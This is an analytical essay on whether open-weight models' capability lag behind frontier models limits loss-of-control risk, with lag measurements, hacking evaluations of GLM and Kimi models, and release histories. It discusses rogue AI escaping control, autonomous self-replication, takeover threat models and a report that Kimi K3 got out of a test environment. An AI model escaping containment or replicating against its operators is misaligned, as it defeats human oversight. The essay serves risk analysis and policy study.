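# Does a capability lag make spreading AI models a minor loss-of-control threat?

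## The argument and what it assumes

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user asks, and the user intends harm. A gang that has a model break into a hospital's records is misusing it. Operators have lost control of an agent, a model that works through long tasks with software tools, if it copies itself to outside servers during an ordinary job and they cannot shut the copies down. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a catalogue of AI catastrophes on the blog Windows on Theory, lists the two separately, with attacks on computer systems and weapons of mass destruction under misuse and the disempowerment of humans under loss of control.

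People can also give control away on purpose. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), Andrew Dickson recalls that in April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an early agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". Nothing serious came of it, but with a far more capable system, this kind of misuse could lead to loss of control.

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever has the weights can reuse or modify the model, which is why CFG's *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts them at the centre of the debate about openness. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users reach a closed model only through its developer, who can watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights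 can do none of these things with copies that others run, and users can remove the built-in refusals by training their copies further.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. Few organisations can build one, but many weaker actors (states, companies, groups or individuals) could run a model close to the frontier if they got hold of it. They might get one in three ways. A developer may publish the weights. A rival may distil a stronger model, which means training another model on its outputs to mimic its capabilities, as the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains. Or somebody may steal or leak the weights, as happened in 2023 when Meta shared its Llama weights with selected researchers and, by Dickson's account, a copy appeared on the message board 4chan within a week.

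Models that spread in these ways usually trail the best ones. The capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a widely available model reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two on the same day. Some researchers argue that the lag makes losing control of a weaker system a minor worry, because by the time weaker actors have a dangerous system, defenders will have stronger ones and will have had months to prepare.

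### Who makes the argument

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the shortest statement of the argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He estimates that the closed frontier has been about six months ahead of the best open-weight model for several years, and he thinks it will probably stay that far ahead. If the closed models are aligned, meaning that they pursue what the people running them want, and an open model is dangerous, the closed models have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. Even after that, Alexander expects the balance between offence and defence to favour the defenders. He therefore calls the takeover threat "limited".

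Alexander gives no reason for that last expectation, but without it, six months of warning would only delay the danger. He also doesn't apply "limited" to misuse, which worries him more. He expects criminals to hack with open models and governments to ban the models after the first serious harm. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI would come without a smaller harm first, because a clever adversary hides until it is ready to strike. So by his own account, the warning has to come from the closed models.

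Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a related point in a comment beneath Dickson's post. Shlegeris works on AI control, the study of precautions that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to get round them. He wrote that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned or controlled their models, even while others build misaligned systems without safeguards. The aligned or controlled models can defend against attacks from the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research. A rogue system seeking money and computers then has to take them from rivals seeking the same things. Shlegeris did not quantify the danger that would remain.

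Dickson reports a bolder version of the argument second-hand. During a week at Constellation, a research centre, in August 2024, he asked several researchers why work on control dealt almost entirely with models inside frontier laboratories. Their most common answer was that dangerous behaviour will appear first in closed models, because those are more capable, and that the lead over open models will then give the world time to react. Dickson named this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". His sense is that most researchers and policymakers hold some form of it, and that this is why they treat loss of control in open models as a "relatively minor concern". He names no one and took no survey, so this is one person's impression, and he disagrees with the view he is reporting.

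As he tells it, those researchers would spend the months differently from Alexander. Laboratories that see trouble would stop releasing open models, or governments would make them stop, and the dangerous weights would never get out. Dickson has four objections:

- Frontier laboratories have grown secretive and may keep a serious incident to themselves.
- Nobody has an agreed standard for what counts as a serious control risk. Researchers had already fallen out over whether experiments in which models schemed against their developers were cause for concern.
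- If one laboratory did raise the alarm, others might go on publishing weights, and a single one is enough to keep a capable model in public hands.
- Policymakers had not committed themselves to restricting open models with dangerous abilities. Even the modest provisions of a Californian bill, SB 1047, had met fierce resistance from industry.

He adds that any restriction would have to hold in every country, take effect in under a year, and stop leaks as well as releases.

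These are good objections to a plan for keeping dangerous weights from spreading, and the companies' 2026 letter supports the one about other developers. They are much weaker against Alexander's argument, which assumes the weights will spread and relies on defence. Only the doubts about secrecy and standards also apply to his argument, because a laboratory that hides or misreads a danger won't warn anyone about it.

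### Five premises

The version that relies on defence needs all of the following.

1. The lag persists.
2. The lag is long enough to use: defenders learn of a dangerous ability early enough, and act fast enough, to be ready when it spreads.
3. Defenders hold the stronger models and can trust them.
4. Strength relative to the defenders decides the outcome, so a weaker rogue system loses.
5. Defenders can reach the rogue system, wherever it runs, and block it or shut it down.

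Alexander bases his expectation that the lag will persist on the record of recent years, though estimates of its length vary from his six months to the year or so that Epoch AI gave in work that Dickson cites. He also says that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve it, so they do not become frontier laboratories. The claim that they cannot improve it is too strong. Another commenter beneath Dickson's post gave the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, the commenter wrote, a thousand worked examples of step-by-step reasoning would have cheaply turned it into a reasoning model, which nobody could do when it came out. A lag that looks like a year at release may therefore shrink as users learn to get more out of weights that nobody can withdraw. A thief who takes a frontier model has no lag at all, and in *Buck's Shortform*, his page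 of brief notes, Shlegeris calls the theft of weights by states a serious threat.

Defenders never get the whole lag to prepare, because somebody must first notice the new ability, decide that it matters and tell the people who can act on it. If the lag is six months, the laboratory needs two months to recognise and disclose the danger, and the owners of exposed systems then need five to protect them, the dangerous model arrives a month before the protections are ready. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the period before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She argues that making the most of such buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. Her advice assumes that the buffer is long enough to be useful, which is the point in dispute.

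The argument assumes that the closed models can be trusted, and Alexander makes this an explicit condition. He expects six months of warning only if the closed models are aligned, and he writes in the same essay that nobody currently knows how to align AI. His conclusion therefore applies to a world in which developers have already solved the hardest problem at the frontier. His only claim about the present is that open-weight hobbyists cannot spoil a safe situation, because the big companies do not have one. Shlegeris requires less, because he thinks a controlled model would work as well as an aligned one. But he has also written that safety researchers underestimate the chance that irresponsibility or competitive pressure will lead developers to deploy powerful models that are plainly scheming. Engineers could perhaps still use such a model to look for software flaws if somebody checked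 its work, but putting it in charge of a national defence against rogue AI would be reckless.

### Smaller and minor

Two conclusions tend to be confused here: that losing control of a widely available model is a smaller threat than losing control of a frontier model, and that it is a minor threat. A threat can be a tenth the size of another and still be enormous. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent from frontier systems and 1 per cent from open ones, no government would call the 1 per cent minor.

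The claim that open models pose a smaller loss-of-control threat than frontier models rests on much weaker assumptions. If the frontier stays ahead, the systems best able to outwit the people overseeing them are in the laboratories, and that is most of what the claim requires. Dickson nonetheless rejects it. He rates loss of control in open models as at least as severe a global risk, and harder to mitigate, because laboratories take at least some precautions and many people who run open models will take none. A less capable system run carelessly may well be more likely to escape control. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the capability gap and how careless the users are, so the claim is plausible but not secure.

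The argument needs all five premises to show that the threat is "minor" rather than just "smaller", and not everyone who holds the argument goes that far. Shlegeris's comment supports only a comparison between a world where the most capable models are well kept and one where they are not. Alexander's word, "limited", falls somewhere between "smaller" and "minor". Dickson describes other people as holding that the threat is minor, and a reply to his next post makes the claim even more strongly.

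### Gap and threshold

Whether a weaker rogue system loses depends on the kind of harm. Some harms depend on the capability gap between attacker and defender. For example, an attacker's model might search a bank's software for a way in while the bank's stronger model searches the same code. If the bank's model finds every flaw the attacker's model could find, and the bank fixes them in time, the attack fails, however capable the attacker's model is in absolute terms.

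Other harms become possible once a model reaches a threshold level of ability, however strong other systems are. If a model is just good enough to guide a small group through making a contagious pathogen, the pathogen will infect people whether or not a better model exists somewhere else. Shlegeris uses the same example in *Buck's Shortform* for what he calls "offense-dominant" capabilities. He argues that wider access to AI is a huge problem only where it does not strengthen defenders to match. He mentions Aum Shinrikyo, which made a serious effort to produce biological weapons and failed because it lacked skills that a model might supply. A shortage of computers would not hold such a group back either, because, as one of Dickson's commenters pointed out, instructions and some help with laboratory errors take a trivial amount of computing.

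A persistent lag keeps defenders ahead in a contest but only delays a threshold harm. Let F(t) be the ability of the best frontier model at time t, and let L be the lag. The best widely available model then has ability F(t − L), and the gap is F(t) − F(t − L). If ability grows at a steady rate r, the gap is r × L, so the same lag gives a wider gap when progress is faster. Now let T be the threshold for some harm. Weaker actors cross it when F(t − L) reaches T, exactly L after the frontier did, however far the frontier has advanced by then. Real ability is not a single number, but the conclusion holds despite this simplification.

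Defenders can use the delay to raise T, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or speeding up vaccine design. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adaptation" for the general idea of reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. For threshold harms, then, protection depends on how well defenders use the lag, and superior strength afterwards helps little.

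This also casts doubt on Alexander's remark that the balance of offence and defence will favour the defenders. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats that balance as depending on how people develop, deploy and control a system, and as able to vary between fields of use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of an "asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", in a passage quoted in *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1*, though he thinks future technology might shift it. The claim that the balance favours defenders therefore needs a separate argument for each field, and it may also need to hold in every field that matters. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in any one domain that is sufficient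 for a takeover, the whole defence fails. The theorem is close to a tautology, but it is a useful reminder that a defender who is stronger on average can still lose.

The distinction matters to a dispute between Dickson and Daniel Kokotajlo. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" ...* (2025), Dickson complained that a well-known forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues had left out open models. Kokotajlo replied that a year's lag means "irrelevance" during an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. Dickson then asked how a rogue AI with the abilities of 2027 could be terrifying in 2027 and not worth a mention in 2028. If the danger is a contest, the answer is that defenders will have advanced so far by 2028 that the old system cannot win. That answer fails if the danger has a threshold, because the old system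 can still do whatever it could do in 2027.

Kokotajlo also addressed the threshold case. He wrote that an "army of superintelligences" with access to American intelligence data would probably find a terrorist group and shut it down before it finished a bioweapon, and would know how to limit the damage if it did not. He said twice that he was not confident of this, and agreed that the answer depends on how fast progress goes. In the notation above, he assumes a very large r. At a slower pace, the same twelve months would produce a much narrower gap, and the army might not exist when the weaker actors got their model. His answer also assumes that the defenders can see and act wherever the group is.

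### Three objections

How much the capability gap limits loss of control can depend on what a rogue system has to do. If it tries to seize power, it has to beat the defenders, so the gap between them matters. A system that only has to keep running and spreading may need no more than a certain level of skill. The main objections to the argument rest on this difference, the shortness of the lag, and the limits on where defenders may act.

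The fast-diffusion objection is that near-frontier models now reach the public so soon after frontier models that defenders cannot finish preparing. It challenges the premise that the lag is long enough for defenders to use. If the lag kept shrinking, the objection would also challenge the premise that the lag will persist.

The objection from replication below the frontier is that a model well short of the best systems may still be able to replicate autonomously, obtaining computers and running working copies of itself on them without human help. Experiments with open-weight models have begun to suggest this. The objection challenges the premise that a model's strength relative to the defenders decides the outcome.

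A rogue system may run on computers inside a state that will not shut it down or let anyone else do so. This objection from sovereign territory challenges the premise that defenders can reach the system. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* explains that a police force equipped with defensive AI could act only on its own state's territory and only after someone had broken a law, while an army that acted abroad might be committing an act of war.

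## How far open models trail the frontier

Several organisations now measure the lag that Scott Alexander estimated at six months. Their results depend on the scale of ability they use and their rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one. In the summer of 2026, different evaluators placed the same model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, anywhere from three to seven months behind the frontier.

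### General ability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it used the index to measure how long the best open models took to reach scores that closed models already had. The lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, which Epoch reported as around three, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch treated an open model as level with a closed one once the difference between their scores was no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

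Epoch AI repeated the exercise, this time for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test was lenient towards open models, because one counted as matching a closed model if it beat it in at least 5 per cent of recalculations from resampled scores. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

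Epoch also measured the capability gap at 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11, which fits a lag of six months better than one of four. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March 2026, so OpenAI took about seven months to gain nearly 8 points. The rise in Epoch's estimate of the lag from three months to four is poor evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the two estimates average different things and four months is well inside the first one's interval. The first averages the lag over levels of ability across almost three years, and the second averages it over the days of a five-month period.

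Single averages also hide large differences between fields. Doubleword's company blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* calculates the lag on 18 benchmarks month by month. The average stayed almost flat at just under five months, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it grew moderately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

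Raschka (2026) made a more recent measurement on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched or beaten its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so two correct measurements a month apart can differ by a month. The other releases Raschka lists ranged from 71 days behind (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) to 175 days behind (Amazon's Ergo, in December 2026).

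### Hacking

An average over mathematics, coding and science questions is a poor guide to whether a rogue system could break into other people's computers, which it may have to do to keep running against its owners' wishes. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this ability separately. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both candidates for the best open model at hacking when they came out. It then found the closed models that had done about equally well and counted the months between the release dates.

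The first test consisted of 70 tasks, each on a single skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI graded 18 of the tasks as suited to a technical person with little security experience, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and 8 to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text they read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, which is a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

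The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs with a limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. AISI found broadly similar results on its other simulated networks.

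AISI's headline range of four to seven months comes from these results, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network must be more than seven months. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. The range describes GLM-5.2, which is the one that matters for defenders because it is the better of the two open models.

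AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shortened. But the evidence for a trend is weak, because the old and new ranges overlap and the new one is based on two models.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. So on tasks it can solve, V4-Pro could make about 45 attempts for the price of one by Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

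AISI lists several limitations of its study. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. The results apply only to hacking. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats the comparison on these networks as weaker evidence than the comparison on narrow tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

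The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a technique from the marking of school exams. CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It chose the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and made a separate fit for hacking. On the scale used in its charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would then succeed about 91 per cent of the time.

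GLM-5.2 came out close to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, a lag of six months. It came out close to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, a lag of four months, the same as on AISI's narrow tasks.

Two weeks later the two institutes published a joint test of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, shortly before its weights became public. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported the gap in capability rather than in months, and it was large. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

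The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to write a program that exploits the flaw. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, against 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests on it, and its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone.

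By the autumn Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Alexander Barry scored it on a version of the Epoch index that measures hacking ability. In October 2026 it was the best open model on that index, with a score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic had reasons to stress the rival model's danger, because it competes with Z.ai and had its own restricted release of Mythos Preview to justify. Still, its finding is compatible with Barry's.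 GLM-5.3 could have crossed the threshold of building working exploits on its own while remaining less reliable at it than Mythos Preview. For harms that depend on a threshold, the five months matter more than the comparison of overall scores.

### Reasons to doubt the figures

Developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large the effect might be. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems (75.3 per cent against 81.0), and by about 36 points on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had not published (41.7 against 78.0). The gap may instead have widened because PortBench is harder, but in that case the public test was too easy to reveal it. The mathematics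 benchmarks in the same assessment are easier still. GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored above 94 per cent on them, so these benchmarks barely distinguish the models.

GLM-5.2's lag was also larger on long tasks, at nearly seven months on the simulated network compared with four on AISI's narrow tasks. A rogue system would have to carry out long plans in unfamiliar surroundings, so the larger figure is more relevant to loss of control.

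The true lag may also be longer because, as Epoch and Raschka both point out, laboratories may hold stronger models than they have released. Whether this helps defenders depends on who can use those models. If a laboratory keeps a system to itself for four months, its staff have four more months to notice a danger, but a hospital gains nothing unless the laboratory warns it or gives it access.

The Decoder suggests that the lag may also be longer in areas where closed developers block dangerous requests. Anthropic's filters stop most advanced questions about hacking, so a rival that distilled Claude would get few examples of that skill. If Moonshot distilled Claude, as an American official alleges, this could explain why Kimi K3 did better on general benchmarks than on exploits. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

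Other considerations suggest a shorter lag. Getting a model to perform at its best takes work on instructions, software tools and settings. Researchers call this elicitation, and AISI did little of it for the open models. Users can spend as long as they like on it, and they can train the weights further, as the Llama 3 405B example showed. A measurement made in the month of release can't include this later work. CAISI and AISI also switched off the filters on the closed American models to measure their full ability. That is the right way to measure the frontier, but many defenders only have the public versions, which refuse some of the work.

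### From lag to gap

How much weaker a model is when it trails by a given number of months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose ability is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and that this length doubles every d months. A model that lags by L months then handles tasks shorter than the frontier's by a factor of 2^(L/d). If the length doubles every four months, the factor is 2 for a four-month lag, about 3.4 for a seven-month lag, and about 5.7 for a ten-month lag, the top of AISI's range for 2025.

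The security research firm Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The lag is about one doubling time, so the factor is 2.

In the same study, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of task it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. This 3.4-fold increase matches the gap created by a seven-month lag if ability doubles every four months. If open models gained as much from a larger budget, an attacker could cancel out the lag by paying for five times as many tokens, and AISI's prices suggest that this would often be affordable. But defenders can raise their budgets too, and GLM-5.2's stall at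 step 11 suggests that more tokens don't always help.

The difference in capability between open models and the frontier can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical frontier that starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, with open models four months behind.

| Month | Frontier model | Open model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
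| 0 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 2 | 16 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 2 | 32 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 64 hours | 2 | 64 hours |

The lag and the ratio stay constant, while the difference in hours grows eightfold within a year. Someone could accurately describe this record as open models keeping up or as open models falling further and further behind. The formula in the previous section, in which a steady lag gives a steady gap of r × L, applies here if ability is measured in doublings rather than hours.

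Which description matters depends on the harm. When an attacker competes with a defender, either the ratio or the difference might decide the outcome, and nobody has shown which. For a threshold harm, which requires a certain level of capability, only the date when the open model reaches that level matters. In the table, that is always four months after the frontier model reaches it.

Gaps in index points need even more care, because these scales have no natural zero, so a percentage difference in scores doesn't measure how much less a model can do. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 at 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Later that year, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on that index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to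 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On the different Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, the same two models scored 337 and 368. The open model's score is 28 per cent lower on the first index and 8 per cent lower on the second.

A sudden jump at the frontier widens the capability gap immediately but does not change the measured lag at first. Suppose that in month 4 of the table a new closed model handles tasks of 128 hours instead of 32. The open model still handles 16, so the ratio rises from 2 to 8. The lag that day is still four months, because the frontier was at 16 hours four months ago. If open models keep doubling at the old pace, they reach 32 hours in month 8, 64 in month 12 and 128 in month 16. The frontier reached all three levels at once in month 4, so the lag is four months, then eight, then twelve. It falls again only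 if open developers also make a sudden jump.

This is why AISI cautioned that its July figures do not predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had produced some of the largest jumps in AISI's results that April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump. The joint test of Kimi K3 showed a wide gap after it, and GLM-5.3 gave the first sign of how long open developers needed to respond. Allowing for differences between the tests, Barry's figure of six to seven months is no longer than the upper end of AISI's July range. On that evidence, the April jump did not leave open models a year behind.

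### Does the lag persist?

Open models have so far trailed the frontier on average. Epoch, AISI, CAISI, Lyptus and Raschka all found this, using different tests and rules. Most of the lags they found for 2026 are between two and seven months, with no clear trend. Alexander's estimate of six months is therefore fair for hacking and perhaps a little long for general ability.

Open models appear to have caught up with the frontier once. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Epoch rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. By Raschka's method, it was 71 days behind. Whether the lag ever vanished depends on the index, but it shrank enough to show that closed models are not guaranteed a lead of several months.

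The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, may fall up to nine months behind. It cites tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation. This is a forecast, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not yet support it. Nobody can measure how long today's frontier models will keep their lead until an open model has matched them.

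The average lags for 2026 are all far shorter than the one-year lag Daniel Kokotajlo assumed when he called open models irrelevant during an intelligence explosion. The difference matters more when progress is rapid. If ability doubled every month, a model twelve months behind the frontier would be weaker by a factor of about 4,000, and one four months behind by a factor of 16.

Defenders also can't plan around the average lag, because a dangerous model may arrive sooner. Raschka's figures for the lag at release range from 64 to 175 days. If owners of exposed systems needed four months to protect them, they would be ready in time for a release like Ergo but about two months late for one like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

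## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: how near-frontier weights spread

Two Chinese companies published the weights of near-frontier models in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights in July, eleven days after launching the model. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but held back its weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot AI's countdown page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), listed the release's features as a new architecture, tool use, a long context window and open weights, with no entry on safety tests.

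Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within three days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model, so a developer short of computing power has a commercial reason to release them, whatever it thinks about openness.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot had promised to release the weights. They measured how far the model trailed the best closed models and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access. Moonshot released the weights on schedule, putting all 2.8 trillion parameters on the model-sharing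 site Hugging Face under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The research outfit Frontier Security later said that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment but had not tried to break into other companies' sites, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

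The hacking ability was partly deliberate, since Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, rose only from 77.2 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 84.5 for GLM-5.3. The gains in exploiting flaws were much larger. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's V8, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within the longer of two time limits, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

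Z.ai had reasons to publish impressive scores for its new model, and its comparisons are not entirely like for like. Its notes describe how it ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench but not how it ran GLM-5.2, whose score of 24.4 exactly matches the one the British and American institutes had published. If Z.ai copied that score, the two models probably ran with different software around them, which may account for part of the gain. The Italian company noze points out in *GLM-5.3* that the ExploitGym scores for the leading American models came from elsewhere. Still, the improvement was probably real, because Anthropic later found strong exploit-building ability in GLM-5.3 in its own tests.

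Z.ai spent the delay on safety evaluations with its partners, and it warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. It claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 are critical or high in severity. These warnings could go on protecting people after the release, unlike the controls on Z.ai's own service. The company acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

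Z.ai announced the GLM-5.3 download on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), though noze dates the files to 25 August. The licence is close to MIT. Its one extra condition is that a company with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. Smaller hosts and people who run the model for themselves need no review.

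By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the original files and 74,544 of one set of compressed copies, which need less memory. One user may download the files many times, so these are not counts of people. In *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported that Z.ai had released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a plain MIT licence while the larger model's weights were still pending. The article gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear how much of the restricted ability was public before the delay ended.

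### Distillation

Moonshot and Z.ai chose to publish. Through distillation, abilities can also spread from a closed model whose developer has published nothing. A rival sends the stronger model, known as the teacher, a large number of prompts and collects the answers, which may include reasoning, code and records of tool use. It throws out the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce the good ones. If the teacher answered prompt x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

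−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The student's developer never needs the teacher's weights.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model trained this way improves mainly on the kinds of prompts in the collected data, so The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters could explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at exploits than on general benchmarks. Its article includes no evidence from Kratsios and no reply from Moonshot. The scores do not settle the matter, because a developer that had not trained its model to hack would get the same pattern.

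Moonshot also had little time to distill Fable 5 on a large scale. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, days after their release. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot would have had to do the work in a few days in June and about two weeks in July, or get access through somebody inside the United States. Either is possible, but a pattern of scores isn't enough evidence for the accusation.

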